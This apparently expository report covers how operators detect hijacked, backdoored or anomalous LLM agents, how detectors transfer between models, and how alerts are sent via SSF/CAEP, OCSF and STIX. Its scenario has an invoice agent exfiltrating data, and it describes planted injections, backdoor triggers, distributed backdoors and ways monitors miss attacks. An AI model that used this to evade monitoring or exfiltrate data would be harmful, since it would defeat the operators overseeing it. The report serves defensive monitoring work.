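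Researchers can plant as many attacks as they need, but a detector may learn to recognise how the attacks were made. Abbasi and colleagues found that the text "2026" appeared in 74% of the harmless training runs in AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic traces, but in under 5% of the attacked ones. In AgentDojo, a collection of recorded runs, at least one of five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of the compromised runs and in no harmless run. Searching for those phrases would achieve an AUROC of 0.998 without using any information about how a hijacked agent behaves.

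In *OpenClawBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 31,264 runs of agents built with the OpenClaw software, then had two people independently label 300 of them. The two people disagreed on 22 runs, almost as many as the 25 that the final labels marked as anomalous. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.621. If people disagree about 7% of runs, their labels can hardly show whether a detector's false-alarm rate is 1% or 2%.

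Labels from different collections may not mean the same thing. Of the runs that completed their task, Liu and colleagues labelled over 9% as anomalous, for reasons such as ignored errors or changes made before the agent had resolved an ambiguity. A definition based on task success might count many of those runs as normal. An operator has to decide what needs action at its own company before it can use anyone else's labels.

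*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes monitors that learn only from healthy runs and raise an alarm when small departures from normal behaviour add up. Measuring how well these monitors work still requires labelled failures.

A small test set makes it hard to predict how many false alerts people will have to review. *AgentForesight* (2026) reports that its detector wrongly flagged 4 of 169 safe runs, or 2.4%. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 6%, or about 60 to 600 false alerts per 10,000 safe runs.

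Test runs must also come from different tasks than training runs. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) keeps all rewordings of a task on the same side of the split, because a detector trained on one version would classify another too easily. Abbasi and colleagues cite a study in which splitting runs at random, instead of by task, raised AUROC by up to 25.8 percentage points.

### Measuring delay

A correct alert can still arrive too late. *StepShield* (2026) measures this with the intervention gap, which is the number of steps from the first harmful step to the alert, averaged over the harmful runs that the detector flags. A negative gap means the detector fired before the first harmful step, presumably in reaction to something harmless. *StepShield* also reports the share of detected runs in which the alert came early enough to intervene. Both figures are useful because one alert six steps early and another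 six steps late average to a gap of zero.

The delay an operator can accept depends on when the harm becomes permanent. If the invoice agent changes a supplier's bank details at step 4 and submits the payment at step 9, an alert at step 7 leaves time to stop the payment. If the maintenance agent deletes a database at step 4, an alert at step 7 comes too late, even though the delay is also three steps.

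*Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a more favourable example. The attacker hides pieces of a malicious program in messages between agents, and the system puts them together only at the end of the run. At its most permissive threshold, the detector flagged 99.1% of unsafe runs, with a median delay of six steps after the first piece arrived. Any alert during these runs came before the pieces could do harm, but a six-step delay might be too long to stop a bank payment.

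Earlier alerts generally rely on weaker evidence. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), one language model monitored another as it researched questions on the web. The monitor predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.680 halfway through a run and 0.806 at the end. The researching model's own stated confidence was little better than chance at the halfway point, with an AUROC of 0.560, but outperformed the monitor at the end, with 0.933. An operator should therefore choose separate thresholds for alerts during a run and for reviews afterwards.

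### Moving a detector to another model

A company that buys a detector usually gets one that its supplier fitted to other agents. In *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, Sanna (2025) tested how well detectors work on agents other than those they were fitted to. Sanna collected 1,198 runs from agents on six language models. Half of the runs contained a planted backdoor, a hidden harmful behaviour that certain inputs trigger. Sanna fitted a detector to each model's runs and tested it on the runs from all six models. The table compares the results with those from other transfer experiments.

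| What changed | What the detector looked for | Familiar runs | Unfamiliar runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Backdoors | 92.7% accuracy | 49.2% accuracy | Sanna |
| The model | Failed tasks | AUROC 0.877 | AUROC 0.786 | Cho and colleagues |
| The model | Anomalies in how the agent worked | F1 0.793 | F1 0.767 | Liu and colleagues |
| All tool names | Hijacked runs | AUROC 0.936 | AUROC 0.674 | Abbasi and colleagues |
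| The whole collection of runs | Hijacked runs | AUROC 0.741 to 0.996 | AUROC 0.473 to 0.520 | Abbasi and colleagues |

In Sanna's experiment, a detector fitted to one model did about as well on the others as guessing, which would have been right half the time. Accuracy recovered to 89.8% when Sanna trained a single detector on runs from all six models. Adding the name of the model that produced each run as an input raised accuracy only to 90.6%, a difference of about two runs in a test set of roughly 240.

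The experiment also can't show how the combined detector would perform on a new model, because the detector was trained on runs from every model in the test. Sanna estimates that with 10,000 sessions a day and backdoors in 1% of them, it would catch 93 of the 100 backdoored sessions and falsely flag about 703 others. About 12% of its alerts would then be correct, compared with 92.9% on the balanced test.

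Liu and colleagues trained a language model to detect anomalies in runs from five models and tested it on a sixth, and F1 fell by only 0.026. Several differences could explain why this worked so much better than Sanna's single-model detectors. Liu and colleagues had thousands of training runs from several models, and their detector used the text of each run, while Sanna's used 51 measurements such as the number of steps and the time between them. All of the agents in *OpenClawBench* also ran on the same software and did tasks from the same test. The result is encouraging for a company that changes only its agent's model, but it is weaker evidence that a detector would work on a different company's agent.

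Some kinds of signal seem to transfer between models better than others. In Sanna's data, half of the ten timing measurements varied widely between models. None of the fifteen measurements of sequence and dependency did, although they were too weak to detect backdoors on their own. Sanna acknowledges that the timing may partly reflect each provider's computers and network rather than the model.

The results of Cho and colleagues also support using the order of steps. They built one finite-state machine from four models' runs on customer-service tasks, and it could follow the runs of all four. This suggests that the tools, the tasks and the surrounding software shape an agent's sequence of steps more than its model does. However, predicting failure became less accurate across models, so agents with similar sequences may not show the same signs of trouble.

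### Moving a detector to other tools and tasks

An agent given a new purpose usually uses new tools. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding a growing share of tool names from detectors trained to use those names. A simple detector that ignored tool names did as well as a more elaborate one that used them once the share of calls to unfamiliar tools reached somewhere between about a quarter and a half. With every name hidden, a detector that learned sequences of tool calls falsely flagged 74% of acceptable runs, up from 4.5%.

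Much of this came from an avoidable flaw. The detector had a slot for unknown tools, but its training runs contained none, so it never learned how to handle them. When Abbasi and colleagues also hid some tool names during training, the false-alarm rate stayed between 5% and 7%.

Thresholds can fail even when a detector still ranks runs well. Abbasi and colleagues left out one field of work at a time, such as banking or coding. Of these tests, theirs is the closest to moving a detector from the invoice agent to the maintenance agent. One detector that converted each step's text into numbers kept an AUROC above 0.9 in every field. But at the threshold from its training data, its false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to as much as 10.6% in some fields, and its detection rate fell to 35% in banking.

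The largest drop in performance came when Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo. None did better than chance, although the same types of detector worked on AgentDojo when trained on other AgentDojo runs. The two collections differ in their tasks, tools, attacks and labels, so the experiment can't show which of these differences caused the drop.

Meta's AlignmentCheck monitor did work on both collections. It uses a language model to check, from the user's request and the agent's actions, whether the latest action serves a goal that the user did not set. Without training on either collection, it reached an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo with each of two models. This fits the idea that the relation between an action and its task carries over better than word patterns or tool names. However, Meta had already evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, which may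 have improved the result.

At a 2% attack rate, most of AlignmentCheck's alerts were false. Its precision with Llama 3.3 was 9.6% on AgentDojo and 7.3% on AgentDrift. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it was 32% on AgentDojo and 5.4% on AgentDrift. Even a monitor that needs no training therefore needs to be tested on the agent it will watch.

Explaining what counts as an anomaly may help such monitors more than telling them the agent's origin. Without training, GPT-5.4 flagged 42% of the runs in a test by Liu and colleagues, although only 14.8% were labelled anomalous. On the 300 human-labelled runs, adding a guide to the types of anomaly raised GPT-5.4's F1 from 0.286 to 0.557 and MiniMax-M3's from 0.303 to 0.704.

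There is less evidence about whether detectors work across agent frameworks. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) examined one warning sign, an agent retrieving something from memory before sending a message. The sign stayed stable when the researchers reworded the agent's instructions to imitate another framework. But both versions used the same underlying program, and the researchers acknowledge that this comparison does not establish that the sign transfers between independent frameworks.

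### Testing on the operator's own runs

A company that wants to use its maintenance agent's detector on its invoice agent should first run the detector without sending alerts. It can check the highest-scoring runs, label a random sample of the others and plant a few realistic attacks in a test copy of the invoice agent. This gives a rough base rate of unexpected behaviour and a threshold suited to the harm that missed problems and false alarms would cause for that agent. The company should repeat these tests after the vendor changes the model or adds a tool.

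Adjusting a detector's threshold without labels can leave it inaccurate. Abbasi and colleagues used 200 unlabelled runs from a new field to bring the share of flagged runs back to its original level. One detector still falsely flagged 22% to 31% of acceptable runs. Another, with the threshold set for a 2% attack rate, caught only 12% to 27% of attacks. A company that adjusted its detector this way could see a normal number of alerts while missing most attacks.

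## Writing an alert that another system can act on

When a score passes the threshold, the detector records a finding that at first only the operator knows about. If the invoice agent is collecting documents for a thief, the bank that accepts its payment orders needs a warning within minutes. The bank has never seen the agent's profile or trace, so the alert must contain or point to whatever the bank needs to decide what to do.

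### The layers of an alert

An alert protocol is an agreed format, vocabulary and delivery method for alerts. It has several layers, each of which answers a different need of the receiver:

| Layer | What it covers | What a receiver needs if it has never met the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | How the message travels and who sent it | A sender it already trusts, and a way to test the connection |
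| Common fields | Which agent the alert concerns, and when | An identifier that matches something in its own records |
| Event types | What kind of thing happened | A short list of terms with fixed meanings |
| Severity and confidence | How serious the event may be, and how sure the sender is | A definition of each level, and the sender's past accuracy |
| Evidence | What supports the finding | Facts it can check, or a reference it has permission to follow |
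| Requested response | What the sender would like the receiver to do | An action it is able to take, and a time when the request ends |

Knowing the sender of an alert matters more to the receiver than knowing the agent, because anyone can write a message claiming that a competitor's agent is dangerous. The bank therefore needs some prior arrangement with the company, but not a separate one for every agent the company runs.

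Existing standards cover different layers. Some work well for delivering warnings with little detail, while others can describe an event at length but can't deliver the description.

### Shared Signals and its access-evaluation profile

The Shared Signals Framework (SSF) is probably the nearest thing to a live warning system between organisations. It comes from the OpenID Foundation, which publishes standards for digital identity. According to the foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group*, the aim is to stop an attacker who has taken over an account at one service from using it to enter others. The OpenID Foundation (2025) announced the final version 1.0 of SSF on 16 September 2025, together with the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), which defines events that SSF can deliver. According to Tulshibagwale (2025), in *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and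 CAEP specifications!*, the two specifications took more than six years of work.

SSF handles delivery and the common fields. Under the *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025), the receiver first fetches a configuration document from a standard location on the sender's website. The document lists the delivery methods the sender supports and, if the sender signs its messages, gives the location of the public keys for checking the signatures. The two sides then set up a stream. The sender either pushes each event to an address the receiver chose or keeps events until the receiver asks for them.

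Each event is sent as a Security Event Token, a small structured message related to the tokens that websites use for logins. It includes the issuer, the intended receiver, the time of issue, the subject and the event. The receiver must check that the issuer matches the one agreed for the stream. Tulshibagwale notes that the framework also lets the two sides verify a stream. Otherwise, a bank that has received no events for a month can't tell whether the company's agents have behaved well or the connection has failed.

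The subject may be a "human or robotic" principal, so an AI agent seems to qualify. However, *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2024) already used that wording in a draft, and neither SSF nor CAEP has since added a subject type specifically for AI agents.

An alert stream can miss short-lived agents. A sender may include all suitable subjects in a new stream or none, and if it includes none, the receiver has to add the ones it needs alerts about. If the maintenance agent starts a test helper that exists for twenty seconds, the receiver won't add it in time. To cover the helper, the sender would have to include all subjects by default or send the alert about the parent agent.

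Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, define eight event types, most of them about logins, credentials and devices. Two could serve as warnings about an agent:

- `session-revoked` tells the receiver that the sender has ended a session, which is one period of access after a login.
- `risk-level-change` tells the receiver that the sender has raised or lowered its assessment of a subject to `LOW`, `MEDIUM` or `HIGH`.

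The first of these needs a carefully chosen subject, because the revocation applies to every session that matches it. A subject can combine several identifiers, such as an application and a session. If the company names the invoice agent's application but not the session, it will revoke all of that agent's sessions, including the healthy ones.

The second event must include the kind of subject and its current risk level, and should include a reason. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale don't define the levels, and they let the sender choose the string for the reason, giving `PASSWORD_FOUND_IN_DATA_BREACH` as an example. Two companies could use different strings for the same departure from an agent's profile, and the bank's software would have to recognise both.

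CAEP has no field for a requested response. Tulshibagwale and colleagues let each deployment decide how to process events, from treating them as information to acting on them automatically. A company's own login service might end the agent's session on a `HIGH` rating, while the bank only records the rating.

Products that support CAEP may not support this event. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) is a draft specification of the minimum features products need to work together, and its use cases cover `session-revoked` and `credential-change`. The Foundation opened a public review of the draft in July (*Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification*, 2026), but on 15 September the working group agreed to revise the text and restart the review.

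### The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) has almost the opposite strengths. It gives security products common names for events and their details, but leaves users to choose how to collect, move and store the data. AWS and the software company Splunk announced OCSF in August 2022, according to *OCSF explained*, an engineer's guest post on VentureBeat.

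The record closest to an alert is called Detection Finding. The version 1.5.0 definition, which the data company Tenzir reproduces in *Detection Finding*, lists fields for severity, confidence, evidence and recommended remedies. Another field, `anomaly_analyses`, can describe normal activity and the deviations that triggered the finding. A company could use it to report that the invoice agent normally opens 30 files an hour but opened 400 in one hour.

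OCSF ties most severity levels to a need for action. "Medium" means that someone must act but the situation is not yet serious, "High" means that someone must act immediately, and "Critical" adds that the problem is widespread. Another level covers errors that are already too late to remedy. Confidence is separate and refers to the accuracy of the rule that produced the finding, which is close to precision.

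After creating a finding, the sender can update or close it, and a receiver that decides the finding was benign or a false alarm can mark it as suppressed.

Developers have added a lot to OCSF for AI systems. VentureBeat's post describes additions in versions 1.5 to 1.7 that help security teams notice unusual behaviour by an AI assistant and follow its tool calls. AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* describes version 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026, which adds fields for AI operations, including the model, the number of tokens it used and the role of each message. It also reports that the OCSF and OpenTelemetry maintainers have begun working together to connect security records with ordinary monitoring data.

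These fields describe what an AI system did, but they may not appear in the alert about it. According to lmodel's *AiOperationProfile*, they attach to records of calls between programs, access to stored data and activity by running programs, but not to Detection Finding. The page is part of an independent rendering of the schema, and lmodel's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)* gives a development version of 1.9.0 as its source, so the official release may differ. If the page is right, a finding about the invoice agent would have to refer to a separate record to show which model it was using.

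OCSF's status as an international standard is also unsettled. AWS expected the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations body for communications technology, to ratify it by June 2026. But ITU (2026) lists a Russian contribution, dated 25 August, that still refers to a draft and to "critical issues" in it.

### STIX and TAXII

STIX is a format for describing security threats, and TAXII is a method for exchanging the descriptions. The standards body OASIS approved version 2.1 of both in 2021. A STIX indicator contains a pattern that other organisations can search for, such as a web address or the digital fingerprint of a file. A separate object, called a sighting, records that someone has seen the pattern. TAXII servers keep these objects in collections, and members with permission can add objects or request new ones.

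This would work well if the maintenance agent's package were a malicious copy with one letter changed in its name. Any company that might install the package, through an agent or a person, could use its fingerprint. It would work less well for the invoice agent's 400 files, because other companies can't search their own systems for a description like "an invoice agent that read too much".

STIX 2.1 has no object type for an AI agent, though its extension mechanism would let a community define one. Delivery may also be too slow for a payment in progress, because a receiver gets a new object only when it next polls the server. Two existing features would help with alerts, since a STIX object can carry a confidence value from 0 to 100 and its creator can mark it as revoked.

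In 2026, the Linux Foundation asked for comments on the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), proposed guidelines for sharing information specifically about agents. TechRepublic's *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat* describes SAFE as a framework for confidentially collecting and analysing security incidents, agent misbehaviour and near misses. SAFE would help companies learn from each other's incidents, but it seems closer in purpose to STIX than to a warning that stops a payment at 10:44.

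### Warnings through agent protocols

Agents already exchange messages through MCP and Agent2Agent (A2A), so it would be convenient to send warnings the same way. The November 2025 version of MCP lets a tool server send log messages to the agent's software. Each message has one of eight severity levels, from "debug" to "emergency", and can contain any structured data.

These log messages travel only from the tool server to the agent's software. The bank's server could use them to report an odd payment to the invoice agent's software, but the company could not use them to warn the bank about its agent. An attacker may also control the software that receives them, so an alert about an agent should have at least one route that doesn't pass through that agent.

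A2A is more flexible. Its messages can contain structured data, and one agent can send updates on a task to a web address that another has registered. The standard task states include "failed" and "rejected", but none means "this agent may be under someone else's control". Developers can add an extension with that meaning and list it in the Agent Card, but only agents that support the same extension could use the warning.

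Both protocols can therefore carry a warning, but neither defines one. A receiver should also use an ordinary program to check the sender's signature and act on the warning, rather than give the text to a language model. Otherwise an attacker could stop an honest agent's payments by writing a persuasive message about that agent.

### Alerts for the invoice agent and the maintenance agent

On that Tuesday, the maintenance agent contacts `packages.example.org` at 10:17 to fetch a package not named in any ticket. The invoice agent contacts `files.example.net` at 10:41. The vendor's operating-system record shows the invoice agent's connection, and the company's monitor receives that record three minutes later. Both agents have broken the rule against contacting addresses outside their permitted lists. The company alerts the bank about the invoice agent and alerts the service that hosts its code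 about the maintenance agent.

The table gives both alerts in full. The fourth column shows whether a receiver can understand each field without the agent's declared profile. If so, the field carries over unchanged from one agent to the other. The last column shows whether SSF with CAEP, or an OCSF Detection Finding as Tenzir lists it, has a place for the field.

| Field | Invoice agent | Maintenance agent | Clear without the profile? | Place in current standards |
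|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The company's monitoring service | The same | Yes | Both |
| Receiver | The bank's payment service | The code-hosting service | Yes | SSF |
| Alert ID | A-1041 | A-1017 | Yes | Both |
| Time of the event | 10:41 | 10:17 | Yes | OCSF; CAEP gives the time when the risk level changed |
| Agent | Bank client 5520, session 7c21 | Code-hosting account 318, session b93e | Yes | Both |
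| Event type | Contacted an address outside its permitted list | The same | No | Both, in the sender's own words |
| Address | `files.example.net` | `packages.example.org` | Yes | OCSF |
| Rule | Destinations, invoice profile version 7 | Destinations, maintenance profile version 12 | No | OCSF |
| Purpose and task | Pay supplier invoices; today's batch | Replace outdated components; the date library | No | None |
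| Origin | Vendor's agent 3.2 on model-a | In-house agent 1.8 on model-b | Yes | OCSF, but apparently only in a separate activity record |
| Severity | High | Medium | No | Both |
| Confidence | High | Low | Yes | OCSF |
| Past accuracy | 3 of the last 4 such alerts needed action | 6 of the last 50 did | Yes | None |
| Evidence | 400 files read, then 38 MB sent to the address | 2 MB downloaded; no ticket names the package | No | OCSF |
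| Link to the trace | Trace and span IDs | Trace and span IDs | Yes | None |
| Requested response | Hold new payments from this session | Hold this session's proposed changes | Yes | OCSF, as a recommended remedy |
| Request ends | 13:00, unless renewed | 17:00, unless renewed | Yes | None |

Both alerts have the same event type, so a receiver that read only that field couldn't distinguish a possible theft from a missing ticket.

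The "Agent" row needs the identifier that the receiver uses for the agent. The company may call it `invoice-agent` internally, but the bank has only the client number it issued. If the alert used the internal name, the bank could verify the signature and read every field but could not find the session it was supposed to hold.

As a CAEP event, the invoice alert might look like this, with shortened web addresses and times in seconds since the start of 1970:

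```
{
  "iss": "company-monitoring",
  "jti": "A-1041",
  "iat": 1791283442,
  "aud": "bank-payments",
  "txn": "case-881",
  "sub_id": {
    "format": "complex",
    "application": {
      "format": "iss_sub",
      "iss": "bank-login",
      "sub": "client-5520"
    },
    "session": { "format": "opaque", "id": "7c21" }
  },
  "events": {
    "risk-level-change": {
      "event_timestamp": 1791283440,
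      "principal": "SESSION",
      "previous_level": "LOW",
      "current_level": "HIGH",
      "initiating_entity": "policy",
      "risk_reason": "DESTINATION_OUTSIDE_PROFILE",
      "reason_admin": {
        "en": "Contacted files.example.net at 10:41. Please hold new payments."
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The company has put the address, the time of the connection and the request into `reason_admin`, a field for explanations that administrators can read. A person at the bank would understand it, but a program would probably detect only that the risk is high. The `event_timestamp`, 10:44, is when the company changed its assessment. A program that reviewed only payments after that time would miss anything the agent had submitted in the previous three minutes.

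The maintenance agent's event would have a different receiver and subject and a level of `MEDIUM`. Its `risk_reason` would be the same.

In OCSF, both alerts would be new Detection Findings. The invoice agent's alert would have severity 4 and confidence 3, and the maintenance agent's would have severity 3 and confidence 1. Programs could read more of the details as separate fields, but the company would still need another way to send the finding to the bank. It could agree with the bank to include the OCSF record as an additional field in a CAEP event.

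Under SSF, receivers must ignore any additional fields they don't recognise, so an older receiver can still process the rest of the event. The company could add the agent's purpose and profile version without breaking the bank's receiver, but it wouldn't know whether the bank had read them.

Subjects can follow a stricter rule, in which the sender declares certain parts of a combined subject critical and a receiver that can't process a critical part must discard the whole event. This would prevent the bank from ignoring half of the identifier and holding the wrong session. But if the company invented a critical part called `agent` and the bank's software didn't recognise it, the software would have to discard the warning.

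### Severity scales that depend on the sender

CAEP has three risk levels, while OCSF has six named severity levels plus separate scales for risk and impact. A CAEP rating of `HIGH` could correspond to High or Critical in OCSF, so a program translating between them has to choose one. If it converts Critical to `HIGH` and then back to High, the alert still marks the problem as urgent but no longer as widespread.

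Senders can also use the same scale differently. One vendor may rate every unknown address as critical, while another reserves that level for confirmed theft. If the bank sorts its alerts by severity, the first vendor's alerts will tend to appear above the second's.

OCSF's definitions only partly solve this problem. Its severity levels indicate how urgently someone must act, but Tenzir's copy defines severity overall as the effort and expense of resolving an event. If a clerk could stop a fraudulent payment of 20,000 in two minutes, the event would be high severity by urgency but low by effort and expense.

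It would help if senders included the possible loss and the time left to prevent it. "Up to 20,000 per payment, and the next payment may go out within four minutes" means much the same to any bank. The receiver could then set its own severity, and OCSF's `vendor_attributes` object lets it keep the sender's original rating alongside its own.

### Missing links to the trace

An investigator who receives the invoice alert will want to see what the agent did just before 10:41. Neither CAEP nor the Detection Finding that Tenzir lists has a dedicated field for a trace ID.

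Putting the trace ID in SSF's existing `txn` field could mislead the bank. The value of `txn` must be unique to the underlying event, although several tokens can share it if they have the same cause. A run may contain two unrelated departures, such as an unlisted address and a payment above the limit. If the company used the trace ID as `txn` for both, the bank would conclude that they had one cause. A separate field for the trace ID would avoid this.

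A finding can also lose its connection to the related activity when one product exports it to another. Cisco's *XDR Detection Findings* explains that the company's security product exports the finding and each related activity as separate records. The receiving system has to match them by shared details, such as an address, or by the IDs of related events. If the activity records arrive late or not at all, the receiving system has the finding but little evidence for it.

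The bank couldn't read the trace with the ID alone, so the company could keep a short extract for each alert and let the bank's investigators request it, without opening all its records to them.

### Private data and hostile text in evidence

The bank needs only a small part of the invoice agent's records, perhaps just the session, the address, the times and the payments that the agent submitted afterwards. Attaching everything is the easiest way to supply evidence, and OCSF has a `raw_data` field for the original record, but the alert could then include suppliers' bank details, the company's payment rules and the text of 400 invoices.

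Removing too much information can make the evidence useless. If the company has replaced account numbers in its traces with scrambled codes, the bank can't match those codes with its own records. For a suspicious payment, the company should send the payment reference that the bank already has, which identifies the account without revealing anything new.

An alert sent to several receivers can expose one company's problems to another. SSF allows a token to name several receivers only if the sender knows they belong to the same organisation. Otherwise, Tulshibagwale and colleagues recommend separate tokens. The company can then send a payment reference to the bank in one token and a package name to the code-hosting service in another.

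An alert that quotes evidence of an attack can pass the attack on to the receiver. For example, if an alert quotes an invoice that contains a hidden instruction, a language model that sorts the receiver's incoming alerts might follow that instruction. The company sending the alert could instead include a fingerprint of the invoice and a description of what the hidden instruction was meant to do, and keep the text itself for investigators who ask for it.

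### Withdrawing a mistaken alert

Suppose the vendor calls at 11:20 and explains that `files.example.net` is its new backup server, that engineers installed the package during a planned update, and that the agent read the 400 files to copy them. The agent still broke its profile, but the company no longer suspects theft. It wants the bank to release the payments and stop treating the agent as dangerous.

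CAEP has no event that withdraws an earlier one. The company can send another `risk-level-change` that lowers the rating from `HIGH` to `LOW`, with the same `txn` value to show that both events have the same cause. The bank will know the risk is low now, but not that the earlier rating was a mistake. If the bank's own detector counts past high-risk ratings, it will still count the mistaken one. A mistaken `session-revoked` is harder to repair, because the agent has to log in again and may have left a payment half finished.

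SSF also forbids the `exp` claim, which sets an expiry time in other tokens. The ban is meant to prevent anyone from confusing an event with a login token. The company therefore can't use `exp` to make the alert expire at 13:00. It would have to agree with the bank on another field, or remember to send the lower rating.

In OCSF, the company can update the finding and then close it, but closing it doesn't show whether the alert was wrong or someone fixed a real problem. The status "suppressed" would show that the finding was benign or a false alarm, but the receiver sets the status, not the sender. A separate set of fields for incidents includes a verdict of "false positive", which the company and the bank could agree to use when the company withdraws an alert.

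STIX has the clearest method for withdrawing information, which is to let the creator of an object publish a new version marked as revoked. An alert protocol could copy this by requiring every withdrawal to include the ID of the original alert and a reason. The bank would also have to forward the withdrawal to anyone it had warned, such as another bank that received one of the agent's payments.

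## Responding to alerts within and between organisations

When the alert about the invoice agent reaches the bank at 10:44, the bank can do anything from recording the alert to cutting off the agent. The company may lose money to a fraudulent payment if the bank does too little, or fail to pay its suppliers if the bank does too much. The best response depends on how strong the evidence is, how much harm a mistake would do, and which parts of the agent's work the organisation receiving the alert controls.

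### Graded responses

A receiver can usually contain a suspect agent in steps:

| Response | Who can carry it out | Evidence that should suffice | Cost if the alert is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the alert | Any receiver | Any alert from a known sender | Almost none |
| Ask a person | The operator, or a receiver with a contact there | A departure that the task might explain | A few minutes of staff time |
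| Require approval for each action | The agent's software, or the service that performs the action | A departure that could soon lead to a loss | Slower work |
| Remove a tool | Whoever runs the agent's software or gateway | Signs that the agent is misusing that tool | Some tasks cannot finish |
| Revoke credentials | The service that issued them | Signs that someone may be using them for another purpose | All work with that service stops |
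| Isolate the agent | Whoever runs the machine or network | Signs that the agent is sending out data or affecting other systems | All outside work stops |
| Stop the agent | Whoever runs its software | Continuing harm that narrower measures cannot prevent | Work may remain half done |

MI9, the Barclays system for supervising agents, also contains them in stages. But the measure in a later row isn't always stronger. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* warns against stopping an agent without revoking its credentials, because someone could restart it with the same identity and permissions.

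Who can take each of these steps depends largely on who built the agent. The company built the maintenance agent, so it can take any of them itself. With the invoice agent, the company can revoke access to its own accounting system, but only the vendor can remove a tool or stop the software, and only the bank can hold a payment.

A service that can't tell which agent is causing trouble may need to block agents as a group. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes "agent channels", which keep agents' traffic separate from other traffic. A bank with an agent channel could close it for an hour while people continued to log in as usual. This would also block every harmless agent using the channel, and would miss any agent that used the website meant for people.

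The rule for deciding when to flag a run also works for choosing a response, if the cost of a mistaken response replaces the cost of a false alarm. Suppose a fraudulent payment would cost 10,000. Asking a clerk costs 10, so it is justified if the probability that the alert is right is above about 0.1%. Holding payments for an hour costs 200 and requires a probability above about 2%, while revoking the bank credentials for a day costs 2,000 and requires one above about 17%. The invoice alert in the earlier example is right 8% of the time, which would justify holding payments but not revoking the credentials.

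Alerts like Tuesday's have a better record, since three of the last four needed action. Four is a very small sample, but 75% would clear all three thresholds. However, once a hold has protected the money, also revoking the bank credentials would prevent little further loss. Revoking the agent's access to the accounting system, where the documents are, would probably be more useful.

### The invoice agent's alert at three receivers

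The company therefore sends its finding to its own login service as well as to the bank. The login service ends the agent's session with the accounting system so that the agent can't read more files. If the accounting system normally accepts an access pass until it expires, it must also receive the alert, or the agent could keep reading files until then. Ending this session doesn't stop payments, because the agent uses separate credentials for the bank.

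At the bank, a program checks the alert's signature, finds session 7c21 and holds its new payments. Holding them is safer than rejecting them, because an agent that receives a rejection may try again or look for another route. The program must also check payments submitted since 10:41, when the agent contacted the unknown address. It finds one from 10:42 that the bank has not yet sent on, and holds that too.

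The agent had already matched two more invoices with their documents, so it submits those payments and then runs out of work. More payments would have been a bad sign, because the agent could not have checked the documents for them.

The bank can't judge the three held payments without the purchase orders, so an accounts-payable clerk at the company reviews them. The amounts and bank details are correct, but the clerk leaves the hold in place because nobody has explained why 38 MB of data was sent to an unknown address.

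At 11:20 the vendor calls and gives its new backup server as the explanation, but a thief could make the same call. The clerk therefore calls the vendor back on the number in the contract before the company withdraws the alert and the bank releases the payments.

If nobody had resolved the case by 13:00, the hold would have ended unless the company renewed it. An expiry time prevents a forgotten hold from blocking payments for days, but it also lets a thief wait for the hold to end. The bank and the company could agree that after a hold expires, a person must approve each payment.

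### Amazon's guidance on automated containment

People respond too slowly to take every first step themselves. AWS warns that manual quarantine can leave a suspect agent running for hours, and recommends that a program act when an anomaly passes a set severity. The program works in this order:

1. It saves the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations.
2. It attaches a rule that denies all access to the agent's role, the account through which the agent gets its permissions. The role itself remains for investigators to examine.
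3. It announces the quarantine to the workflows that depend on the agent.

Each workflow that depends on the agent should have a circuit breaker, which is code that switches to a safe alternative when the agent is unavailable. Without one, the workflow may fail. For the invoice agent, the alternative might be a queue of invoices for clerks to pay by hand. AWS also recommends that more than one person authorise the agent's return to service, and that operators test the whole procedure every quarter.

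Saving the agent's state first preserves evidence that might otherwise disappear, but the agent can keep acting in the meantime. A delay of a few seconds may not matter for the maintenance agent, whose changes still need a reviewer's approval. For the invoice agent, asking the bank for a hold before saving anything would be safer.

The company also can't save the invoice agent's memory, because the vendor hosts it. The contract would have to require the vendor to save it on request.

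The same sequence can serve both agents, but AWS advises deciding separately for each agent which measurements should trigger it. For example, an operator might track the commands a coding agent executes and the emails a customer-support agent sends. AWS presents this as best practice and gives no test results.

### AIR and agents that repair their own mistakes

Cutting off an agent limits further damage but doesn't repair the damage already done. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes Agent Incident Response (AIR), a system in which the agent does some of the repair itself. Each AIR rule has a trigger (the tool whose use activates the rule), a check (a description of an incident in ordinary language) and a remedy.

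For example, after the agent runs a program, a rule may check whether a sensitive file has ended up in an unprotected folder. If so, the agent deletes the copy and confirms that no others remain. A rule for the maintenance agent could check after each installation whether a ticket named the package. If none did, the agent would uninstall the package.

The agent checks the relevant rules after every tool call. After repairing an incident, it abandons its original task, then writes a new rule that blocks similar plans in future runs before it carries them out.

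Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on three agents that used GPT-5. One wrote and ran code, one handled objects in a simulated home, and one used a web browser. The researchers gave them risky tasks from existing tests and judged by hand whether an incident had occurred and whether the response was adequate. Adding up the results for each kind of risk gives these totals:

| | Code agent | Simulated-home agent | Browser agent |
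|---|---|---|---|
| Risky tasks | 750 | 250 | 210 |
| Incidents | 567 | 143 | 47 |
| Incidents detected | 542 (96%) | 143 (100%) | 44 (94%) |
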